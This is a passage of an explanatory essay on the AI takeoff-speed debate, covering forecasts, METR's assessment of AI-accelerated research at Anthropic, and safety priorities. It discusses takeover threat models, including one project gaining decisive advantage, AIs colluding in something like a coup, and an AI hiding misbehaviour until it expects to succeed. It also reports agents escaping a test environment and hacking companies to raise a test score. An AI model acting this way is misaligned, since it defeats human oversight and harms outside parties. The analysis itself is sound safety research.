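The lengths are rough, partly because the gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the events. But someone who fully accepts Cotra's forecast could report a takeoff of less than a year or of more than four years.

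Some of the milestones would also be hard to notice or would come too late. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just do it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that by the time AI reaches supremacy in production, every country will depend on a fully automated military and AI could easily take over the world.

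The last milestones may be much further away than Cotra thinks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never happen. They disagree about, among other things, the shortcomings of humanoid robots and the unwritten knowledge that manufacturing requires. If Lee is right, a takeoff defined as ending when AI production is fully automated might never end, even if AI research sped up enormously.

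### A threefold speed-up in an ordinary economy

Suppose AI research runs at three times its previous speed for two years before human-level AI arrives, while world output keeps growing by 3% a year and batteries, materials and robots improve at their usual pace.

| Measure | Reading | How it classifies these two years |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Up 6% in two years | No takeoff yet |
| AI abilities | Six years of progress in two | Steep but possibly smooth takeoff |
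| Speed of AI research | Three times the old rate | Takeoff under way, past Anthropic's twofold threshold |
| Physical technology | One year of progress per calendar year | No takeoff yet |

If METR's time horizon, a measure of AI ability, grew at three times its recent pace, it would double every 44 days and grow about 330-fold in a year, instead of sevenfold.

In this case, Christiano would be right about AI's role in research but probably wrong about the economy. If output doubled in the year after human-level AI arrived, the takeoff would be fast by his definition. Physical technology would so far fit both the abrupt curve and the curve with no takeoff, and only later progress could show which was right. By Kokotajlo's conditions, the speed of takeoff would depend on facts that none of the four measures includes. Takeoff would be slower if ten companies shared the speed-up and the public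 was alarmed than if one company had kept it secret.

### Why "human-level" may not name a single moment

AI is already superhuman at some tasks and weak at others, and people disagree about whether it has reached human level overall. This makes it hard to date the arrival of human-level AI, which most of these comparisons use to separate two periods. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Planned Obsolescence reports that the commentator Dean Ball considered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, or at least thought it met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and many others who worry about AI risk disagreed.

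In one hypothetical case, AI reaches human level at programming in 2026, at judging research in 2029 and at managing people in 2032, and takes another six years to become vastly superhuman at each. If human-level AI means matching people at one important skill, it arrives in 2026, and takeoff lasts 12 years, until AI is vastly superhuman at all three. If it means matching people at all three, it arrives in 2032 and takeoff lasts six years. By 2032, though, AI is already vastly superhuman at programming and halfway there at judging research.

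A strict definition of human-level AI favours the gradual view, because more of AI's effects come before any AI meets it. Under a loose definition, the same effects come afterwards. Two people using different definitions could agree about what happens in every year from 2026 to 2038 and still disagree about whether weaker AI transformed the world first.

AI's weakest skills may matter most in AI research, because the tasks that AI does badly limit the speed of the whole process. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the forecasts in *AI 2027*, therefore suggests reading each milestone in that scenario as the date when AI's weakest essential skill reaches the required level.

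Measuring many skills separately would show more than a single date. Epoch AI has made a first attempt at this for AI research. It divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, but repeating them would show whether the least automated tasks were catching up or falling further behind.

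The unevenness of AI's skills also strengthens Kokotajlo's argument against using economic output as the measure. If the skills that matter most for power arrive together, AI could go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and output would rise too late to give any warning. If they arrive separately, output would be a poor guide to the danger, because AI could gain the skills needed to speed up the economy long before or long after those needed to take control.

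## Predictions and evidence from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for forecasts they could bet on, but most of their disagreements concerned events just before AI transforms or ends the world. The clearest exception was about AI's performance in competition mathematics, and the result is now known. Newer evidence covers economic growth, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up AI research, but the gradual and abrupt views lead to different predictions about only some of it.

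### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best school students attempt six problems. Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance that AI would be technically able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He later set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and described how losing would change his mind.

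In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's way of forecasting. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a probability of 67%. In information theory, doubling the odds counts as one *bit* of evidence. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, here log₂(16/8) = 1. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

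One bit is weak evidence, since moving from even odds to 99% would take almost seven independent results of this strength. Christiano also agreed with a commenter that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be too much, because neither man had thought carefully about the question. The commenter suggested raising the weight by about 5%.

Some other forecasts were more accurate than either of theirs. One commenter gave 30%, and the prediction market stood at 58% until a user bet it down to 40%. A forecast of 40% scores 1.3 bits higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. The result is therefore at least as much evidence that both men underestimated AI's progress in mathematics as it is that Yudkowsky understood that progress better.

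Christiano had said that an AI gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on the steady scaling of machine learning. That is slightly more than one bit of evidence, since one bit would double the odds and take him to 46%. A gold medal would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he thought it would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extend.

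The details of the contest suggest that the medal came early without a jump in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rates the hardest problems 50. The five problems that the models solved had ratings between 5 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, and no AI found the right answer. In May, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30. At the previous year's Olympiad, Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems, including one rated 40.

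Models already on the market also came fairly close in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned much of the credit on two others, although it had several attempts and used a lot of computing to choose among its answers. Epoch AI considers reliability the main advance, because the experimental models had one submission each and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

Gold also depends on reaching a threshold score, which was unusually easy for models with these abilities in 2025. Most Olympiads have two hard problems, but this one had only one. In a typical year, the same models might have solved four problems and missed gold, and Christiano would have won the bet. He had worried that one of AI's four tries might happen to suit it, so he had made a sharper forecast, a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem. No AI solved the hardest problem in 2025.

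The difficulty of the problems AI could solve increased gradually in 2024 and 2025. The bet therefore counts mainly against Christiano's forecast of when AI would master hard mathematics, and only slightly against his belief that AI improves smoothly.

### World output and AI revenue

The test that Christiano proposed in 2018, whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, has no result yet. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and the world economy is still growing at about 3%. Both views implied that growth would still be ordinary at this stage. Yudkowsky expected it to stay ordinary until the end, and Christiano expected it to take off only as AI became able to do a large share of all work.

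For this reason, Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble designing a bet on growth. In the comments on the Olympiad post, Yudkowsky named three things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends, fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and a training run costing $10 trillion. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and expected $10 trillion training runs only after people had faced the main risks from AI, but he was happy to bet on growth. He suggested that Yudkowsky should win if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but found these terms unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

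AI revenue rises before output does. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers.

A change in the mix of companies could explain much of the apparent acceleration in these figures. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI starts with four times Anthropic's revenue and keeps growing 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic keeps growing tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, though neither company has sped up. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it earns most of the total. By November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was asking Christiano why revenue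 growth was slowing.

Revenue grew rapidly but fairly regularly for several years, as Christiano would expect. This growth is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who had allowed that programming tools might make a lot of money.

Regular growth in revenue doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Suppose AI companies start with revenue of $100 billion in a world economy of $100 trillion, all of their revenue counts as additional output, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. The table shows what would happen if AI revenue kept growing at each of Todd's three rates. No real industry could grow that fast for long, but the calculation illustrates how the definition works.

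| Yearly growth in AI revenue | Time until the first one-year doubling of world output begins | Growth of world output in the four years before that | Type of takeoff by Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 5.9 years | 102% | Slow, but only just |
| 4.7-fold | 3.9 years | 53% | Fast |
| 8-fold | 2.5 years | 31% | Fast |

AI revenue grows at a constant rate in each row, yet two of the three cases count as fast takeoffs. Economic growth would also look normal until late. If AI revenue grew 4.7-fold a year, world output would be growing by only about 4.4% a year two years before its first one-year doubling began. So normal growth in 2026 is compatible with a slow takeoff in the 2030s, a fast takeoff in a few years, or no takeoff.

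### Smooth trends in ability

Tests of AI's abilities have mostly shown steady improvement. METR (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a roughly thousandfold increase. Progress has been faster since 2023, but without an obvious jump.

The gradual view predicts a curve like METR's, and the abrupt view is compatible with it because its defenders expect the sudden jump to come later. The result is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that scaling up language models would already have produced a sudden leap to general ability. The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

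### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest new evidence is about AI research. It bears on how long AI will provide only a moderate speedup to that research before it can provide an enormous one.

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside look at this question so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on training, staffing, AI use and the test results of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

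METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall pace of progress on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier rate; 1.3 times or 3 times would not be surprising |
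| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | A majority, perhaps about 80% |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

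METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is probably not real. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing its models with theirs hides part of Anthropic's real gain. The lower figure matters for Christiano's forecast because he expected AI to double the speed of research across the whole field, not just at one company.

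The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's model Mythos was a single step up and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models' results rule this out. A single step has very different implications from a lasting acceleration, because progress returns to its old pace afterward.

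METR is least certain about what caused the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra compute for experiments, rather than training, is a likely cause. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, a fourfold increase in compute for experiments would by itself double the rate at which a company finds better algorithms. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with that position over the following weeks.

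Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR could describe it only in general terms. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge between them.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

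Anthropic's account changed over about three months. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

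The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

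The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could meet the threshold based on a forecast. A forecast would be weaker evidence about takeoff than a measurement, and METR's measurement is consistent with a true figure well below two.

### Cotra's extrapolation

On 6 November, the day after METR published its report, Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argued that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast.

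1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing for training. If each normally supplies half of the progress and the growth in computing stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms normally supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
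2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Speeding it up two- to threefold then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, researchers need even more help to keep up the same pace, so the current figure may be about ten.

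Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, close to her estimate, though people are often bad at judging how much AI helps them.

The estimate holds only if AI speeds up nearly everything researchers do. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double the researcher's output. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to take over or greatly speed up at least 90% of the work. Kwa also has his own model of the gain, which some of his colleagues dispute.

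If each gain in ability speeds up research further, a simple extrapolation of METR's result, which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. Progress would be much slower under Christiano's 2021 guess that AI's contribution would double in about a year once it was comparable to people's. If AI accounts for 0.8 of Anthropic's current pace of 2 times the earlier rate, and that 0.8 doubles annually while the other 1.2 stays the same, progress will run at 2.8 times the earlier rate in a year and 4.4 times in two years. METR's assessment can't show which course is right, because it measured how much progress has accelerated so far. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes continued acceleration more likely but doesn't show how fast it would be.

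Tadepalli objects to the last step for another reason. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI can automate AI research, but they doubt that an AI that excels at it would soon excel at everything else, because it would lack data from other fields. METR's evidence is about well-specified tasks and AI research, so it gives them no reason to drop this doubt.

### How forecasters changed their minds

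METR's result was higher than many informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, so Greenblatt could still be nearly right. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly and thought others should have changed theirs earlier. Six weeks before, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for the model Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times.

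Christiano's change is the most relevant to the takeoff dispute. In an earlier interview with Patel, he had fairly long timelines, with a 15% chance of powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he gave three days of lectures on the state of AI and spoke to Patel again, as a private citizen.

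In the new interview, Paul Christiano said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow. He meant systems much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. His main short-term worry was that AI is automating its own development, which would rapidly increase the amount and quality of that work. He thought it urgent to find out whether AI able to overthrow a government was three, six or twelve months away.

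An OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He also wanted AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft, saying, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

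The two sets of forecasts may not refer to exactly the same milestone, but the change is still very large. He had previously thought even 2030 unlikely. The new figure also applies only if nobody slows development, and Christiano thinks it pretty likely that people will need to slow it in some way.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying he is generally very happy with many of his past AI predictions. Mowshowitz finds Christiano's current picture remarkably close to the one Christiano might have drawn in 2016, apart from the timing. But the timing affects the rest of the picture, because an intelligence explosion that begins in 2027 leaves weaker AI much less time to transform the economy than one that begins in 2040.

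Early in 2026, Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027. He changed his mind because of METR's report and AI's progress in mathematics and other fields where answers are easy to check.

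Mowshowitz was more cautious about the near term, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people had started to treat superintelligence then as the baseline. These revisions do not independently confirm one another, since most of these people were reacting to the same few weeks of news, and above all to the same METR report.

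Some researchers still expect advanced AI to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

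This disagreement will produce more evidence than the Olympiad bet did. If the explosion happens in time, Kokotajlo's forecast will score at least 1.3 bits better than Erdil's. If it doesn't, and Kokotajlo's probability is only just above 50%, Erdil's will score about 0.7 bits better. But this disagreement is also about dates, and an explosion in 2028 could follow two years of turmoil or surprise nearly everyone.

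### Whether events have confirmed either view

Christiano's account of AI research has fit the evidence well. Coding assistants have steadily improved, as he predicted in 2021, and Anthropic now seems to be in the stage at which AI is mediocre at improving AI. The start of this stage is hard to date, but it has lasted for months even if AI's contribution became important only in early 2026. That is longer than the month or hour that Yudkowsky suggested as possibilities in 2021.

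Yudkowsky's view of the wider economy has also held up well. The economy is growing at its usual rate, and forecasters who take superintelligence in 2027 seriously expect it to arrive before weaker AI has changed that rate. Christiano would not have expected a boom by 2026 on his earlier timelines, so ordinary growth does not mean his prediction failed. It becomes a problem for the gradual view only if powerful AI arrives as soon as he now thinks it might.

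The evidence on public alarm is mixed. Christiano wrote in 2018 that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged, most people would probably be alarmed. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. AP (2026) covered METR's findings on the day they came out, under a headline that mentioned calls for a slowdown. Concern has therefore spread well beyond safety researchers, but a warning from the head of an AI company is poor evidence of what most people think. Yudkowsky predicted that alarm would not lead to an effective response, which is harder to judge this early.

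One reader of the Olympiad post wrote after the result that they had lost track of which underlying models had produced the disagreement. The confusion is understandable, because Christiano had expected takeoff to be both late and smooth. When AI advanced sooner than he expected, it was easy to conclude that he had been wrong about smoothness too. Most of the surprises since 2021 have been about when advances happened. Abilities have still improved smoothly, but the earlier dates leave less time for weaker AI to transform the world.

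This period could be very short. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027, one year after Christiano's interview. For world output to have doubled over the preceding four years, it would have to grow by about 83% in the last year, assuming 3% annual growth in the first three. In this scenario, AI research would have sped up gradually, as Christiano expected, while the world economy looked much as Yudkowsky expected until the last few months. If superintelligence doesn't arrive until the late 2030s, there will still be time for the boom that Christiano predicted, and the ordinary growth of the early 2020s will be weak evidence about which of them was right.

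## What the disagreement changes about safety priorities

People who work on AI safety have to choose projects before anyone knows how takeoff will go, and Cotra's argument suggests that the two views point to different priorities. An abrupt takeoff would give little warning, might produce AI unlike anything people had tested, and could put one project far ahead of the rest. A gradual takeoff would probably bring more warning, more useful tests and more competitors, though each is open to dispute.

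### How much warning people will get

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that he had only just appreciated how much takeoff speed should affect his field's priorities. He argued that if takeoff is abrupt, the danger of an AI takeover will never look much more obvious than it did then, so the people who already worry about extinction will have to do most of the research on *alignment*, getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. If takeoff is gradual, weaker AI will show many of the same problems first, and companies will assign many people to work on them.

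In the gradual case, safety researchers are in effect collaborating with future AI developers, who will be more numerous and perhaps less careful. Shlegeris thought researchers could contribute most by working out which problems those developers will neglect. He came to believe that developers would try simple versions of well-known proposals anyway, such as having two AIs argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers more easily. If he is right, a researcher in a gradual takeoff adds little by inventing the simple version early, but a lot by finding out where it breaks down. In an abrupt takeoff, the simple version might not exist in time unless somebody builds it now.

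Warning also matters for policy. A government that has seen weaker AI cause trouble can base its rules on real cases, and campaigners can have proposals ready for when officials want them. If the first serious failure is irreversible, officials have to act before it happens, on arguments alone.

One critic of Shlegeris's post doubted that a gradual takeoff would make the danger clearer, because training AI to give answers that people rate highly removes the faults people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Shlegeris replied that users would still notice misbehaviour in products they used daily, as they had with Facebook's news feed, and that small disasters would also make the danger more obvious. The critic answered that Facebook changes its feed when users complain, so the problems that last are the ones nobody notices.

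So far, events have gone more as Shlegeris expected. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called recent AI misbehaviour "a warning shot to us all", in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

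The danger is therefore more obvious than it was in 2022, even though the world economy is still growing at its usual rate. People may get a warning from AI itself long before they see an economic boom. But later warnings may be less clear because, as Yudkowsky argued in 2021, an AI that judges its chances well will not misbehave until it expects to succeed.

### Whether tests on weaker AI will carry over

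If each generation of AI closely resembles the next, researchers can find a problem in one model, fix it, and check the fix on its successor. They can also use a model they trust to help align a slightly better one. Both methods depend more on smooth progress than on slow progress, because neither would work across a large jump between generations, even if the generations were years apart. People who expect such a jump have more reason to work on theory in advance. Byrnes, for example, expects brain-like AI, and researchers could learn little about it from experiments on today's language models.

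But even if AI improves gradually, experiments on it may not be very useful. Another critic of Shlegeris's post imagined engineers correcting a self-driving car with a thousand separate fixes, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car ends up driving well most of the time, but the fixes don't help with any other AI. If companies handle most problems this way, a gradual takeoff could produce a lot of safety work that doesn't help with the most dangerous systems.

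A third commenter argued that theoretical work would be valuable now even if everyone were certain of a gradual takeoff. Some research takes a fixed amount of time no matter how many people work on it. If takeoff lasts three years, Davidson's median estimate in 2023, and a problem takes ten years to solve, researchers must start seven years before takeoff begins. Everyone with a supercomputer must then understand and accept the solution, which could also take years, since scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Developers can also choose a safer kind of AI only if somebody works out early which kinds are safer.

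The main reply is that AI could do much of this research itself, turning ten years of work into one. That is plausible for research whose results people can easily check, but less so for deep theoretical questions, where people would have trouble telling a correct answer from a persuasive one. Those questions are therefore a good choice for human researchers today on either view. Experiments on current models become more valuable the more smoothly someone expects AI to improve.

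### Whether one project can pull ahead

According to Astral Codex Ten, someone who expects an abrupt takeoff can hope that the first team to build transformative AI will control the whole process. A sensible team could then do everything right without lobbying any government. This makes it important to get the technical details right beforehand and to have influence inside the leading laboratory. The slower someone expects takeoff to be, the more they should work on helping governments and companies steer a stream of new technologies.

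The plans would also differ. A laboratory preparing for an abrupt takeoff might need to decide in advance who can stop a training run and which tests a model must pass before anyone connects it to the internet. A government preparing for a gradual one might need rules it can revise every few months, support for people who lose their jobs, and ways to keep rivalry between countries from turning into war.

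Kokotajlo challenged part of this reasoning in 2019. Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a project would need a lead of only about four months to three years. Technology companies often have leads of that length, so Kokotajlo saw at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world even in a gradual takeoff.

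In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he retracted a central step of this argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so it is one year ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rivals will find those 100 ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company would need 1,000 secret ideas.

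A company that made all its own discoveries and kept them secret could keep its lead in time as its rivals sped up, because its own research would speed up too. Kokotajlo compared this to two cars accelerating on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leading company gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, however, most of its acceleration also helps its rivals, and its lead in time shrinks sharply.

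Christiano also objected that a project that kept its innovations to itself would fall behind projects that sold theirs, because it would need chips, energy and technology from the rest of the economy. But a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could also tax a booming economy to pay for a secret project. Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could.

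Kokotajlo's retraction weakens the case for expecting one winner in a gradual takeoff, but he still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain one. The company would not have to fight the US government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". Influence at a leading laboratory would still matter, particularly if companies keep more of their research secret.

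### Whether a gradual takeoff would be safer

One reader of *Takeoff Speeds* argued that a gradual takeoff would in some ways be worse than an abrupt one. If a single aligned AI appears abruptly, it only has to be capable enough to stop people from building a dangerous one. In a gradual takeoff, an aligned AI may have to compete with several other superintelligences, some of them misaligned. Making an AI safe probably makes it somewhat less capable, so the safe systems would start at a disadvantage.

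If there are several AIs from different developers rather than a single AI, they could watch one another. This protection fails if the AIs cooperate against people. In 2021, Kokotajlo thought it plausible that powerful AIs would join together in something like a political coup.

Christiano agreed with his reader that neither kind of takeoff is strictly easier. He did not expect plans that work only in a fast takeoff, or only in a slow one, to do well in the real world, which is messier than either scenario. He had more confidence in a plan that works in several simple situations than in a collection of plans that each suit one. Persuading the head of one company to be careful does little good if five others are a month behind, and a five-year programme of new laws does little good if AI takes over in the second year. Better security at AI companies helps in both cases because it makes it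 harder for rivals to steal a model and for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

In his 2020 essay on the takeoff debate, Ngo noted that even the gradual view predicts much faster change than most people expect, so settling the dispute may change little. Christiano made a similar point in 2018, warning that a gradual takeoff would last only a few years and that people could easily fail to respond well unless they prepared. Both views imply that a government that assumes it has decades should start preparing now. The disagreement matters more to someone choosing between a job at a laboratory and a job in government, or between theory and experiments.

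### The case for reaching human-level AI soon

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Two people outside OpenAI, neither of them fully convinced, reconstructed the reasoning in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023). They identified four premises:

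1. A gradual takeoff is safer than an abrupt one.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be gradual if human-level AI arrives soon.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get safely through a gradual takeoff that starts soon.

They support the first premise by pointing out that a gradual takeoff gives governments time to respond and lets researchers use each model to help align the next. One argument against it is that many competing AIs would be more dangerous. They answer that if human-level AI arrives soon, the competitors will mostly be today's leading companies, which may find it easier to cooperate than the companies and governments that would replace them.

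The second premise relies partly on the idea of a *compute overhang*, which is computing power that developers could use for AI but do not yet use. If developers wait, more and better chips accumulate, and AI capabilities could jump when somebody uses them. The other support for this premise is that in 2023 there were only a few leading laboratories, all of them Western and most concerned about safety.

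A commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another pointed out that the supply of chips doesn't have to keep growing. Chip production depends on a fragile international supply chain, so a few countries or companies could slow it, and a delay in AI development would create less of an overhang. The argument also gives AI companies a reason not to expand the chip supply themselves, since more chips make a sudden jump easier.

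The evidence for the claim about coordination is mixed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that China is only about four to eight months behind the United States in AI, so Western companies can no longer slow down without considering Chinese ones. But staff at several rival American laboratories have since jointly called for ways to control the pace.

One commenter tested the third premise with a rough calculation. If better algorithms and better chips each provide half of AI's progress, a six-month pause in AI research sets progress back by only three months, because chips keep improving. Developers gain six months now, but the next stretch of progress takes three months less. The pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month today. Another commenter guessed that it is ten times as valuable for alignment research,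 in which case the pause gains six months now and loses the equivalent of 30 later. If chip production also paused, no time would be lost later.

Time before takeoff may be worth more than this argument assumes. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that longer timelines would let today's AI spread through the economy, where it could improve government decisions and defences against biological attack. The same AI could also spread misinformation and help more people develop bioweapons, but the essay concludes that the benefits outweigh these harms.

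The fourth premise rests on three assumptions: leading companies will slow down together once tests reveal a dangerous ability, AI can do much of the alignment research, and checking that research is much easier than doing it. One reader saw no way for people to evaluate an AI that had become smarter than them.

Another reader used invented probabilities to defend acceleration. The reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, alignment is hard and takeoff can be abrupt, and acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, alignment is merely tricky and overhangs matter a lot, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged across the two worlds, humanity's chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it.

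Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed rise from 5% to 50%. If restraint gave humanity a 45% chance in the hard world instead of 1%, the two policies would be equally good. The argument for short timelines is reasonable if chips keep accumulating whatever anyone does and companies can cooperate now but not later. Both conditions depend partly on policy, so they are a poor reason to rule out slowing down.

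### Plans to slow AI down

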